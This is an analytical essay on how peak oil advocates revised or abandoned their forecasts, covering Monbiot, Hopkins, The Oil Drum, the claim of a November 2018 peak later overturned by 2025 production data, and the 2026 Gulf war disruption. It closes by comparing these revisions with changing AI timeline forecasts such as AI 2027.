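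Suppose a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance that depletion causes a peak before 2035, a 50 percent chance that falling demand does, and a 30 percent chance of no peak by then. Heinberg's definition includes both kinds of peak, so by that definition she is 70 percent sure of peak oil. If a depletion peak has a 50 percent chance of wrecking the economy and a demand peak only a 2 percent chance, the chance that a peak wrecks the economy is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 11 percent. If her 70 percent referred to depletion alone, that chance would be 35 percent.

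Heinberg acknowledges the difference between the two causes. He admits that forecasts of a peak early in the century were wrong, says that the debate largely moved on to peak demand, and notes that most economists think such a peak is still years away. He himself thinks the world peak "is probably upon us" because supply is faltering, with American shale close to its limit and growth in Brazil, Canada and Guyana barely offsetting declines elsewhere. Under the broader definition, that forecast could fail and still appear to have come true. If output peaked in 2030 with oil at $50 a barrel, incomes rising and Saudi Arabia holding back oil it couldn't sell, the world would have reached peak oil as he defines it, but without the shortage he warned about.

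## Recantations and quiet exits

Richard Heinberg has kept forecasting a shortage, with later dates and a wider definition. Other advocates announced that they had been wrong, though they did not all give up the same belief. An advocate can give up the date of the peak, or the expectation that society will collapse, and still believe that geology will end the growth of oil production. Many more people left the movement without explaining why, and their silence is not evidence that they had stopped believing.

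### What Monbiot gave up

In July 2012 Monbiot wrote in the Guardian, "The facts have changed, now we must change too." He named failed forecasts by Hubbert, Campbell, Deffeyes, Pickens and Simmons and concluded that all of them had been wrong, including himself in a general "we". This was slightly unfair to Campbell, whose forecast was mainly about conventional oil.

Monbiot also explained why the theory had appealed to environmentalists. They had failed to move governments and voters with the moral case against fossil fuels, and they hoped an economic case would work better. He admitted that they had never been sure whether they wanted the peak to happen, because it might shock the world into a better economy or drive people to worse fuels, such as petrol made from coal.

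He now thought a peak was "unlikely to happen for a very long time" and that the supply problems of the past decade had "more to do with money than geology", because low prices before 2003 had put investors off difficult fields. He also gave up the idea that depletion would destroy the industrial economy that was causing it, which he called the "automatic correction". He still believed that burning fossil fuels was wrecking the living world, but he no longer expected a shortage to stop it, and he wrote that he could see no solution.

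His main evidence was a new report by Leonardo Maugeri, the former oil executive whose forecast for American tight oil later proved roughly right. Maugeri had analysed projects in 23 countries and expected world production capacity to grow by a net 17 mb/d, to 110 mb/d, by 2020.

Maugeri's forecast for 2020 was too high. World output of all liquids was about 100 mb/d in 2019 and fell to about 94 in 2020 because of the pandemic. Capacity, which is what producers could pump if they chose to, also includes the few million barrels a day that OPEC was holding back before the pandemic, but it was still 5 or 6 mb/d below his forecast. He had assumed a long-term price of $70 a barrel, and oil was cheaper than that in most years from 2015 to 2020. By 2025 the world was using about 104 or 105 mb/d and OPEC had some 4 mb/d to spare, so capacity had nearly reached his figure about five years late, and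 optimists can also claim to have been right but early.

Monbiot was unwise to rely so heavily on one optimistic report, but his conclusion depended only on output continuing to grow, not on it reaching 110 million barrels a day. Output did grow, whereas the groups that Jeremy Leggett cited in reply had expected it to fall by 2015.

### Two replies

Rob Hopkins, who started the Transition movement of towns preparing for life with less oil, answered Monbiot within days in Transition Culture's *Some Transition reflections on George Monbiot's announcement* (2012). He objected that geologists had long known about the Bakken's oil and that Campbell's graphs had always shown a huge second half of the oil age. He also relayed critics' claims that Maugeri, in his report, had counted Saudi capacity that nobody had seen in use, expected an implausible increase from Iraq, and overstated American shale.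 The critics had a point about Iraq, where Monbiot had expected the largest increase, but they were wrong about shale, and American output grew far more than Iraq's.

Two of Hopkins's other arguments were weak. He cited an energy return of 1.5 to 4 for oil shale, a rock that must be heated to yield oil, although Monbiot had warned readers not to confuse it with the oil in the Bakken. He also wrote that conventional oil had been in "sharp decline" since 2006, but its output had barely changed since then.

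When Transition began in 2005, Hopkins wrote, a supply crunch seemed imminent, oil at $200 a barrel only a few years away, and sudden change inevitable. He now conceded that "we underestimated the resilience" of the industrial economy, at least in finding new ways to extract oil. He kept the geological argument but turned to debt as the more immediate limit on growth. His example was an Irish beekeeper who had borrowed heavily to build a big house with oil-fired heating, then lost his job and could no longer keep warm. Hopkins admitted that this was mostly the result of the debt crisis, but said the cause made no difference to the man.

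Whether the predicted crisis comes from debt or from an oil shortage matters to the forecast, because a debt crisis can ruin people even when oil is plentiful. Hopkins recommended the same local energy and food projects as before, which may well be worthwhile for other reasons. A commenter from Chile told him that Transition groups there had chosen not to base their work on peak oil.

Ugo Bardi conceded less. In *Enough fossil fuels to fry us all* (Resilience, 2012), he wrote that Monbiot was wrong about peak oil, because he had trusted and misread an optimistic study, but right about the danger to the climate. Bardi thought a peak would have had to come at least twenty years earlier to help the climate.

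### Smaller admissions

National Geographic's *Peak Oil Flip-Flop* (2013) is a more modest recantation than its title suggests. Its author had assumed, like "lots of folks", that the recession had only interrupted the rise in oil prices, and that they might climb even faster once the economy recovered. But prices had not passed their 2008 high. The author gave up that expectation and turned to two new reports that forecast a peak in demand. In one of them, *The Death of Peak Oil*, the investment firm Boston Company argued that people cut back whenever oil costs more than 3 to 6 percent of national income. Steven Kopits had used a very similar limit to explain how scarce oil was hurting the economy.

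Euan Mearns first presented his obituary for peak oil as a lunchtime talk to petroleum geologists in Aberdeen. According to the copy at Colectivo Burbuja, he had planned to describe three nails in the theory's coffin, but realised while writing that he needed a fourth, which was that production was still rising. He wrote that scientists should update their views when new facts come to light. He also stopped worrying about net energy, which he thought would probably not be a problem for decades.

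He continued to argue that the industry had to work hard just to replace the output of declining fields. He also suspected that the end of cheap fossil fuels meant the end of capitalism, which had lost its ability to pay savers a return. This is still a forecast of serious harm, but the harm is slow and hard to date or check.

Stuart Staniford, a former editor of The Oil Drum, wrote in Resilience's *What The Oil Drum meant* (2013) that "the data have spoken" and the world had not passed its peak in oil production. He didn't know when it would. He thought events had refuted both extremes. Daniel Yergin had kept expecting production to surge and prices to fall, while an Oil Drum contributor called Ace had kept forecasting that output would start to plunge at once and that oil would pass $200 by the end of 2012. Staniford acknowledged that his own predictions had not been perfect either.

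He then predicted that oil was unlikely ever to stay below $100, since Saudi Arabia needed about that much to balance its budget and could cut output to get it. The price crash of 2014 soon proved him wrong. He also predicted that the rich countries would never again use as much oil as they did in 2005, which has held so far. Econbrowser named Mearns and Staniford as two of the more thoughtful people to have changed their minds. They were right to give up the date, but both then became too confident about the price.

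In a 2015 post, the physicist who writes Do the Math moved his forecast of peak oil to a later date. He opened with a mock recantation, announcing that oil was infinite and that drillers would move on from shale to slate, marble and granite. He still thought a peak likely within "the next decade or so", but admitted that he no longer felt the same urgency.

Some ordinary believers have described how they stopped believing. One wrote online, when oil had fallen to about $80, that he had believed in a severe crisis mainly because the people around him did. In about 2012 he came to expect a long plateau instead, with prices that might reach $200, and he had never expected to see $80 again. Another had accepted in high school that shale would barely return the energy used to extract it. His doubts began with an article on The Oil Drum, a peak oil website, about a new way of burning heavy oil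 underground to make it flow.

Others still expected trouble but revised its source or pace. On PowerSwitch, a British peak oil forum, a user discussing Mearns's post wrote that the world economy had proved remarkably good at absorbing shocks and that climate change might well strike first. Another PowerSwitch user now expected a "long grind" and called peak oil a process, not an event. That description is harder to disprove than a dated forecast because it gives no date to check.

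| | Date of the peak | Geological limit on supply | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monbiot, 2012 | Given up | Mostly given up | Given up |
| Hopkins, 2012 | No longer imminent | Kept | Still feared, now through debt and climate too |
| Mearns, 2013 | Given up | Kept | Replaced by slow economic decline |
| Staniford, 2013 | Given up | Kept for traditional oil | Rejected |
| Do the Math, 2015 | Ten to twenty years later | Kept | Less urgent |

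Only Monbiot gave up most of the geological argument. The others were not necessarily being stubborn, because shale was much better evidence against an early peak than against the claim that old fields decline. But advocates who keep the argument without a date can tell a government little about when to act.

### Why The Oil Drum closed

On 3 July 2013 the board of The Oil Drum announced that the site would become an archive at the end of the month. Rembrandt (2013), in *An End to Eight Years of The Oil Drum*, attributed the decision to a shortage of good new articles as contributors drifted away and to the high cost of running the site. Critics attributed it to the decline of the theory itself. John Kemp of Reuters (2013) reported in *The Death of Peak Oil* that Forbes magazine had compared the theory to the California condor, once widespread and now nearly extinct.

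The people who ran the site rejected that reading. One of its founders published a rebuttal, *To Forbes* (2013), complaining of false assumptions. According to Kemp, the site's explanation was that peak oil had become a mainstream idea and repeating the basics had become counterproductive. The energy writer Chris Nelder, quoted in Resilience's *Peak oil lives!* (2013), blamed burnt-out volunteers, falling traffic and too little original work.

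Readers' comments under the announcement suggest that money was not decisive. Several readers offered donations, and one offered to host the site on his own servers, but the board went ahead. One guessed that a small group had grown tired after eight years. Few commenters seemed to have stopped believing in peak oil. One had moved to a community that used no fossil fuels. Another had learned so much from the site that he got a senior job producing oil and gas. A third had not commented for years because there was "nothing new to learn".

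A last post from The Oil Drum (2013) listed where readers could find its main contributors' later work, and several of them went on arguing for an early peak. Mearns sat on the board that voted unanimously to close the site, and that summer he also wrote that the theory was dead. Staniford had left in early 2008, five years before he announced that the data had settled the question. According to an introduction to Mearns's 2016 essay on The Automatic Earth, that website's two founders had stopped contributing to The Oil Drum by about 2007 because the editors didn't want articles on finance, which the founders considered the more urgent crisis. Of these departures, only Mearns's may have coincided with a change of mind about oil, and he soon started his own energy blog and returned to the subject.

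Public interest in peak oil fell before the price of oil did. Kemp counted references to peak oil in the British Library's archive of UK websites and found just over 1,000 in 2004, 115,000 in 2010 and 42,000 in 2012. Such counts depend partly on how many pages the archive collects, but a drop of more than 60 percent in two years is large, and oil still cost about $110 a barrel in 2012. This timing counts against *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed* (Big Gav, 2016), which argues that the movement faltered once oil prices came down. Boredom may explain more of the decline. Staniford compared his monthly production graphs to watching paint dry.

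### The organisations that faded

The American branch of the Association for the Study of Peak Oil, ASPO-USA, once held conferences in Washington that members of Congress attended. John Michael Greer, who had blogged about peak oil since 2006, surveyed what was left of the movement ten years later in an essay that Resilience reprinted. He called ASPO-USA "apparently moribund" and noted that it had stopped holding its conferences years before. A separate attempt at a national conference in Pennsylvania had lasted three years. The Post Carbon Institute had taken over Energy Bulletin, one of the two leading peak oil websites, and renamed it Resilience. Greer thought that both had drifted from their purpose and that the American Transition movement was stuck. He wanted peak oil to remain the main subject, so he judged groups harshly when they broadened their interests.

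The peak oil movement lost some people for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Randy Udall, who had co-founded ASPO-USA in 2005, died in 2013 at 61, according to the tribute in Energy Skeptic's *Peak oil in the Congressional record 2013*. Many others had barely joined, and Alice Friedemann recalls in Energy Skeptic's *Review of Schneider-Mayerson* that most visitors to a peak oil group in Oakland never came back. She thought the subject was too depressing to attract a following.

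### What surveys of believers found

The best evidence about ordinary believers comes from Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, an American scholar who studied them mainly between 2007 and 2011 through surveys, interviews, online forums and meetings. Schneider-Mayerson (2013) estimated in *National Decline as the End of the World* that between 2005 and 2010 more than 200,000 Americans came to believe that scarce resources would soon bring down industrial society.

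His survey respondents were mostly readers of two blogs, according to *Peak Oil* (Resilience, 2017), Frank Kaminski's review of his book. One blog belonged to James Howard Kunstler, author of the bestseller *The Long Emergency*, and the other to Kathy McMahon, a psychologist who called herself the Peak Shrink. Between 75 and 80 percent of respondents were men, and about 90 percent were white. According to Friedemann's review, 56 percent described themselves as liberal or very liberal and only 7 percent as conservative.

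All but 11 percent of respondents had acted on the forecast. Nearly three-quarters had stockpiled goods, 53 percent drove less, 32 percent had bought more efficient cars, and one in five had changed occupation. The sociologist Bello (2021) reports in *Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, Peak Oil*, a review in French, that 26 respondents had left their partners because of their beliefs. More than half of all respondents had never met another believer in person.

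Schneider-Mayerson was struck that such left-leaning people prepared privately and largely ignored politics. He attributed this to the spread of libertarian attitudes in America and to the movement being mostly online. Kaminski and Friedemann objected that he had overlooked Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman who helped found a peak oil caucus. Friedemann also listed cities with peak oil task forces. These are good examples of political action by leaders, but they don't show that most followers took part.

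After shale production took off, Schneider-Mayerson sent out another questionnaire. Bello reports that only 10 percent of respondents had begun to question their belief, and that the others' fears now centred on the climate. But a follow-up survey easily misses people who have left the movement. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people answered the first survey and 400 answered the second, with 40 of them expressing doubts. If half of the 600 who didn't reply had lost their belief, the true number of doubters would be 340, or 34 percent. Schneider-Mayerson's book came out in 2015, so the survey was probably also too early to record much of the reaction to the fall in oil prices.

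The original sample was also biased, because Kunstler and McMahon, who both linked to the survey from their sites, wrote for people worried about collapse. Friedemann, who had been part of the peak oil community since 2000, had never heard of McMahon. The results represent committed readers of alarming blogs better than they represent the engineers who argued over decline rates at The Oil Drum.

### Greer and Bardi explain the failure

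Greer accepted that people throughout the movement, including its serious members, had made failed predictions. He traced these failures to an assumption that geology alone, regardless of prices, would determine how fast companies extracted the remaining oil. He had warned about this in April 2007, but he thought the movement was by then too invested in its predictions to listen.

He did not think wrong predictions were enough to end a movement, since economists and pundits often survive them. He thought the greater damage came from advocates expecting events to prove them right and planning accordingly. ASPO-USA opened a lobbying office in Washington with a paid director before it had secured long-term funding. Transition groups wrote plans for town governments to use once the peak became undeniable. Few people worked on persuading the public, and when events did not prove the advocates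 right, nobody knew what to do next.

This fits the fall in interest between 2010 and 2012, when oil was expensive but nothing dramatic was happening. It also suggests why the comparison with economists is misleading. Economists have salaries and university posts that outlast a bad forecast, whereas The Oil Drum depended on volunteers, and a movement that relies on attention can't survive many uneventful years. Mearns wrote that he had not worked during his seven years there.

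Greer gave up less than his criticism suggests. He still expected the end of the industrial age to be "an ugly mess" and proposed reviving the cause under another name, with net energy as its main argument. He also believed producers would have to shut their more expensive sources whenever oil fell below $80, though shale companies later set records at much lower prices.

Bardi (2018) blamed the audience more than the forecasters for the defeat of the peak oil idea. In *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later*, which introduced a paper published in an energy journal the following year, he conceded that the movement had missed the date of the world peak and misjudged unconventional oil, but maintained that the historical data had never given compelling reasons to dismiss the idea. He wrote that it lost "not because it was 'wrong' but mainly because it was a minority opinion", one that clashed with the general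 belief in endless economic growth.

Peak oil was already a minority opinion in 2005, when it was gaining followers and was the subject of a hearing in Congress and a report for the US Department of Energy, so its minority status can't explain its later decline. The evidence had changed, and the two errors Bardi conceded concerned the claims that had made the warning urgent. He is more persuasive on the movement's faults. He wrote that nothing in the model supported treating the peak as an apocalypse, and that talk of storing food, guns and ammunition had put off decision-makers. In the same post, though, he described humanity as running towards "the Great Cliff".

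Both men wrote as people who had stayed in the movement, and this affects nearly everything known about its later years. Suppose a forum has 60 moderate members and 40 who expect collapse. If half the moderates and a tenth of the others lose interest and leave, 30 moderates and 36 pessimists remain, and the pessimists' share rises from 40 to 55 percent. Even if no member had changed their mind, anyone comparing the forum's posts before and after would think its members had become more extreme.

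## The claim that world oil peaked in November 2018

Some of the people who stayed in the movement kept tracking oil production every month, and they claimed that world output of crude plus condensate had reached its all-time peak in November 2018. The claim looked right for almost seven years, until figures on the advocates' own website refuted it.

### Earlier dates from the same website

Ron Patterson started that website, Peak Oil Barrel, after The Oil Drum closed. In one early article he asked whether September 2014 would prove to be the all-time peak. By December 2015 he put the high at 76.7 mb/d in July of that year, using a database he had assembled himself (Patterson 2015). For OPEC countries the database counts only crude, so its totals are lower than the US government's. He wrote that he was "more convinced than ever" that 2015 would be the peak year.

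Output outside OPEC had slipped since December 2014, and excluding the United States, it had been flat for 12 years. Patterson expected Russia's output to start declining in 2016. Any growth would therefore have to come from OPEC, and he thought OPEC was obviously "producing flat out". He thought only Iran could add much, perhaps 0.5 mb/d, and that this would merely replace losses in other member countries. The low oil price fitted his account, because governments short of money had to sell every barrel they could.

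He had inferred that OPEC was at its limit mainly from its production figures, which can't show whether a country is holding back. His later Peak Oil Barrel post, *OPEC October Production Data*, counts against the inference because it shows that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both broke their late 2016 production records in October 2018.

In that 2018 post Patterson again said some OPEC members were pumping all they could. His evidence for Kuwait was better this time, since the country had gone from about 20 drilling rigs to 44 while its output stayed flat for more than six years. In the comments he named 2019 as the peak year and again said he was "more convinced than ever", though his two missed dates should have made him less confident.

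### The month and its believers

World oil output fell from 84.5 million barrels a day in November 2018 to 81.2 million in July 2019, according to Peak Oil Barrel's *EIA Non-OPEC Oil Production Updated to July 2019*. The post attributed most of the fall to cuts agreed by OPEC+, the alliance of OPEC with Russia and other exporters, but said OPEC would probably never regain its old highs because its fields were always declining.

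The November figure was high because producers were responding to a tight market. Buyers had feared losing oil from Iran, which faced American sanctions, and from Venezuela, and the price of Brent passed $86 in early October. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* for November 2018 shows the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia all producing at record levels. The IEA had warned in July that the extra oil from Russia and the Gulf was using up the world's spare capacity. Producers were making an unusual effort, and several cut back soon afterwards.

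Some advocates were much surer than others. In the summer of 2018, a reader commenting under Peak Oil Barrel's *OPEC July Crude Production Data* placed the peak "right about (synchronize watches)… now", a few months before the November 2018 high. A year later, when another reader asked "Is this IT?", one reply predicted several bumpy years and then permanent decline, but called this an educated guess.

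Dennis Coyne, a regular contributor, offered a scenario in which output would level off at 85 mb/d between 2023 and 2027. He warned that most of his past guesses had been wrong, usually too low. One reader, Hickory, had expected a shortage to come sooner and more abruptly. He decided that the world economy might cope after seeing Coyne's curve, which fell by about 1 percent a year after the plateau. Another reader still thought the scenario meant the end of the world as we know it.

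In February 2022, Alice Friedemann of Energy Skeptic wrote that the peak might have arrived but that it takes five years of hindsight to tell. She applied that test in a later preface to the same page, announcing that the peak was "officially here!" because output in November 2023 was lower than in November 2018 (Energy Skeptic, 2022).

The view also appeared outside peak oil websites. A 2025 newspaper column carried by Magzter, a digital newsstand, said crude output would probably remain below its 2018 peak in 2026. It called the period the industry's first lost decade since the 1980s.

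### Why five years was not long enough

Waiting helps test the claim only if output would normally have set a new record in the meantime. Suppose someone gives November 2018 a 50 percent chance of being the final peak. If it is, output will certainly stay below that level for five years. If the peak is still to come, there might be only a 10 percent chance of such a long gap in ordinary times. Five years without a record would then raise that estimate from 50 percent to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91 percent.

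But OPEC+ cut output in 2019, the pandemic reduced demand in 2020, and sanctions restricted Iran, Venezuela and later Russia. If those events made a five-year gap 60 percent likely even without a final peak, her belief in a final peak should rise only from 50 percent to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 63 percent. (The probabilities are invented.) A longer wait would not have settled the matter either, since American output took 48 years to pass its 1970 record.

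The EIA also revises its figures. It collects production data from many governments, and some of them report late or hardly at all. For several years it repeated the same number for Qatar, then revised it. In July 2018 it showed Canadian output falling by 0.42 mb/d, while Canada's regulator showed a rise of 0.13 mb/d. The EIA's total for November 2018 has changed little, from 84.51 mb/d in the 2019 post to 84.59 mb/d by 2025. Still, a new record set by a margin of 0.1 mb/d could easily disappear in the next revision.

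A better test is whether producers could pump more if they tried. If fields are exhausted, companies have little spare capacity (output they could start quickly and sustain for some months), extra drilling yields little, and prices rise. Producers who are holding back can raise output when they choose, and prices tend to fall as output grows.

Spare capacity is hard to verify until a producer uses it, and advocates had long distrusted Saudi Arabia's claims. Friedemann's page quotes a 2021 article by S. Watkins, who argued that the kingdom normally produced only about 8 mb/d and could barely exceed 10. Watkins had averaged Saudi output since 1973, which is a poor way to estimate what a country can produce now. But he was right that an official capacity figure doesn't prove a country can produce that much oil.

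### The record falls

OPEC+ began unwinding its production cuts in April 2025, which tested the claim that output had peaked in 2018. World output rose from 83.3 mb/d that month to 86.4 mb/d in September, although some of the increase came from outside the alliance, including Canadian plants returning from maintenance. Such a rise in five months, in a year when Brent averaged only $69 a barrel, is very hard to explain if producers were already at their limit.

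In July 2025, monthly world oil production exceeded its November 2018 level for the first time. Peak Oil Barrel (2025) reported this in November 2025 under the headline "July World Oil Production New All Time High". According to Peak Oil Barrel, the EIA's September 2024 outlook had forecast that the monthly record would be broken in November 2025, four months later than it was. OPEC still had about 4 million barrels per day of spare capacity that July.

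| Month | World crude plus condensate (mb/d) |
|---|---|
| November 2018 | 84.5, later revised to 84.6 |
| July 2019 | 81.2 |
| June 2025 | 84.2 |
| September 2025 | 86.4 |
| January 2026 | 84.5 |
| February 2026 | 86.7 |
| May 2026 | 73.7 (projected) |
| December 2027 | 87.8 (projected) |

A contributor who signs himself Ovi compiles these monthly totals from EIA data. His *Record High February World Oil Production* gives 86.66 mb/d for February 2026, more than 2 mb/d above November 2018. That margin is far too large to be a rounding error or an ordinary revision. Much of February's increase from January was a rebound, however. His *January World Oil Production Drops* explains that a winter storm had reduced American output that month and a fire had stopped Kazakhstan's Tengiz field. September 2025 was only 0.2 mb/d lower than February, so February's total was not exceptional.

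Yearly averages, which are less noisy, support the same conclusion. Ovi's *December World Oil Production Slides* puts the highest 12-month average around 2018 at just under 83 mb/d. A comment by Coyne under that post implies an average of about 85 mb/d for 2025, the level he had suggested six years earlier for the start of a plateau. He had given both a quantity and a range of dates, and so far his forecast has been much more accurate than those that put the peak in 2015, 2018 or 2019.

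By October 2025, output had passed the old record, but the data did not yet show it. That month, a reader called Iver asked Patterson how his "doomer predictions" were going. Ovi replied for him, in a comment under his own *June World and Non-OPEC Oil Production Rise*, that the world was heading for an "upcoming phony peak". He argued that Saudi Arabia was raising output because President Trump wanted cheaper oil, and that supply already exceeded demand by 1.5 to 2 mb/d.

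Ovi may well have been right about the Saudi motive, and refineries did take only part of the extra oil. Figures in Peak Oil Barrel's *OPEC Monthly Oil Market Report February 2026* (2026) imply that refineries processed about 0.4 mb/d more crude in 2025 than at their 2018 peak. But the theory was about how much oil producers could supply. The surplus strengthens the refutation, because producers who set a record while pumping more than buyers want have not reached a limit.

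### The world without the United States

Part of the old case still holds if the United States is excluded, though the figures conflict. Patterson's 2018 post put the high for production outside the United States at 73.41 mb/d, in November 2016. Ovi's 2026 post gives 72.97 mb/d for February 2026 and calls it a new high, although it is 0.44 mb/d below Patterson's figure. Both used EIA data, so either the agency has since lowered its 2016 figure by at least that much, or Ovi's comparison doesn't go back to 2016.

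On either reading, output outside the United States hardly grew in nine years. Ovi projects 73.39 mb/d for December 2027, almost exactly Patterson's old figure. OPEC also remains below its former highs of 34.4 to 35 mb/d. Subtracting Ovi's total for other countries gives OPEC output of 31.6 mb/d in February 2026, or about 32.5 mb/d with Angola, which has left the group since those highs. Ecuador has also left, but it produces too little to close the gap.

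This pattern is real and shows how much the world has depended on American growth, but it doesn't show that the other fields are exhausted. OPEC and its allies began cutting production just after the 2016 high, as they did after the 2018 one, and were still restoring the withheld production when war interrupted them in 2026.

### Friedemann changes her mind

Friedemann rewrote her page after the 2025 figures came in, and its title now begins "Peak crude oil did not happen in 2018". Few advocates have retracted a date so openly. She wrote on Energy Skeptic, her website, that experts had told her $100 oil in 2022 probably prompted the new projects behind the increase, and that the usual forecast for the peak was now 2030 to 2032. She also wondered how accurate the data were, since about a third of the world's oil travels in shadow fleets that evade sanctions.

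The correction leaves the argument unchanged. Further down, the page still says that EIA data show a global peak in 2018. The preface proposes 2026 as the likely peak for both the United States and the world, then adds, "There is no need to guess an exact date." In her view, the important points are that oil is finite and that its output seems close to declining.

A government could sensibly prepare for a peak without knowing the year. But Friedemann had treated the passing of five years as confirmation of her claim, so she can't dismiss the date as unimportant once it counts against her. A claim that output is close to declining also needs at least a rough date, and she had been describing output as near its limit since before it rose by the latest 3 mb/d.

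She based her new candidate for the peak on a testable prediction that wells shut down during the Iran war would lose pressure and never fully recover.

### The war of 2026

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel closed the Strait of Hormuz, the tanker route out of the Persian Gulf. Producers that can't ship their oil soon fill their storage tanks and have to shut their wells. Using the EIA's June outlook, Ovi projected that world output would fall by almost 10 mb/d in March and to 73.7 mb/d by May, which is 13 mb/d, or 15 percent, below February.

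Prices soared, and the world drew down its stocks by 462 million barrels between the start of the war and the end of October. Anyone looking only at these usual signs of a geological limit could have wrongly concluded that oil was running out, because the signs are useful only while producers are free to export.

The recovery was uneven. Saudi Arabia pumped 7.1 mb/d in June and 8.2 in July, during a brief ceasefire, as Novruz reported. Its output was still only 8.4 in September but jumped to more than 10.5 in October, when OPEC+ as a whole reached 97 percent of its pre-war output, according to International Business Times' *Saudi Arabia Keeps Increasing Its Oil Production* (2026). This counts against Friedemann's fear of lasting damage. The missing 3 percent may include some ruined wells, but exports were still restricted, and BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf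 exports recover* (2026) reported continued attacks on shipping.

Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports the IEA's estimate that world supply of all liquids reached 105.4 mb/d in October. That was 2.9 mb/d less than a year earlier, compared with an average shortfall of 8 mb/d from March to September. A Chinese-language Xinhua report by Cui (崔, 2026) gives the IEA's yearly forecasts, in which supply falls by 4.8 mb/d in 2026, then rises by 6.6 mb/d to 108.1 mb/d in 2027. The 2027 figure would be a record for a full year, about 1.8 mb/d above 2025. Before the war, the IEA's *Oil Market Report* for February 2026 had forecast 108.6 mb/d for 2026, so the new forecast implies that the war delays supply growth by more than a year.

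EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in October, also forecasts that Gulf output will keep recovering, with exports constrained until the end of the year. It forecasts an average Brent price of $96 in 2026 and $84 in 2027. Ovi's extension of the agency's June outlook shows crude plus condensate reaching a new monthly high of 87.8 mb/d in December 2027. Coyne had dismissed the American part of an earlier version as wishful thinking because companies weren't adding rigs. His objection looks weaker now that weekly American output has passed 14 mb/d.

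### What would make February 2026 the peak

The year 2026 will not be the peak year, because the spring collapse will leave its average output well below that of 2025. February 2026 could still be the highest single month. EIA publishes its world figures with a lag of about four months, so if output follows Ovi's projection, the data showing a new record should arrive by about April 2028.

A missed deadline would prove little, however. The IEA expects demand of about 104.3 mb/d in 2027, 3.8 mb/d below its supply forecast. Replacing the 462 million barrels taken from storage would absorb 1.3 mb/d for a year. The remaining 2.5 mb/d or so would have no obvious buyer, and OPEC+ would probably cut output again before letting that much oil accumulate. Advocates could then have another long gap after a record, again caused by production cuts.

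Showing that geology had set the limit would require output to stay below its February 2026 level while the strait was open, OPEC had almost no spare capacity, and prices were high enough to pay for new wells. Two or three years of that would be strong evidence. Those conditions are unlikely to hold all at once before 2028, so nobody could reasonably declare February 2026 a geological peak until about 2030. If output stayed low while oil was cheap and OPEC had ample spare capacity, falling demand would be the better explanation. Lasting war damage in the Gulf could also keep output down, but that would not be evidence of a geological limit.

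Coyne has made a forecast that could be proved wrong sooner. In October 2025 he pressed Iver to give a date and a confidence interval, then gave his own estimate of a 50 percent chance that output would peak between 2028 and 2030, at 85 to 88 mb/d.

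## How AI forecasters have revised their dates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Many AI forecasters attach a probability to a range of years, as Coyne did. Some of them, like the peak oil advocates, expect great harm to follow soon after the date they give.

In 2010 a commenter on LessWrong, an early online forum for discussing the dangers of AI, compared peak oil advocates with singularitarians, who expected machines to become vastly more intelligent than people. Both groups attracted engineers, stood outside the mainstream, extrapolated curves from real data, and thought life couldn't go on as usual for much longer. The commenter found it odd that such similar people expected such different futures. Another reader replied that a person could believe both, unless peak oil was about to bring down society.

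Despite the resemblance, singularitarians expected growth in computing power to continue, while peak oil advocates expected growth in oil production to stop. A new record for oil output was therefore evidence against an earlier peak, whereas a new record for AI brings the predicted milestone closer.

*Lessons From Peak Oil*, an essay from July 2025, argues that the oil forecasts failed because advocates underestimated new technology, treated reserves as fixed, ignored how high prices change behaviour, and doubted people's ability to adapt. The essay suggests that warnings about AI may repeat these errors by assuming that nobody will learn to control it, but adds that past mistakes don't justify complacency. This is a fair challenge to claims about AI's danger, but it doesn't show that the forecast dates for powerful AI are too early, since someone who underestimates new technology will expect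 it too late. The feedback also differs, because high prices brought more oil and relieved the shortage, while AI that helps with AI research should make the next AI arrive sooner.

### A scenario named after a year

The best-documented series of AI dates comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within the year 2027. The group's forecasts refer to several milestones, listed here from the easiest to the hardest:

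| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
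| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all of them |

The scenario used a "superhuman coder", slightly stronger than the Automated Coder of the later forecasts.

*AI 2027* uses the year its authors thought most likely, but their medians were later. If a forecaster gives 10 percent to 2026, 25 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028 and smaller amounts to each later year, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and they kept 2027 partly because it would have been "annoying to change". Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder.

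Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* summarises the group's later complaint that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent had exaggerated the delay by comparing the year it had originally considered most likely with its new median forecasts. The newspapers did make that mistake, but the group had put that year in the scenario's title and didn't add a note explaining the difference until November 2025.

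### Later, then sooner

The dates moved later at first. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. This was in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before it could do all the coding.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, were far behind. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent,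 less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

In the scenario, coding is fully automated about 21 months after publication, at the start of 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, that would take 21/0.65, or about 32 months, which means late 2027. At 75 percent, it would take 28 months, which means August 2027. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and allowing for that moved the date for the 65 percent pace to mid-2028.

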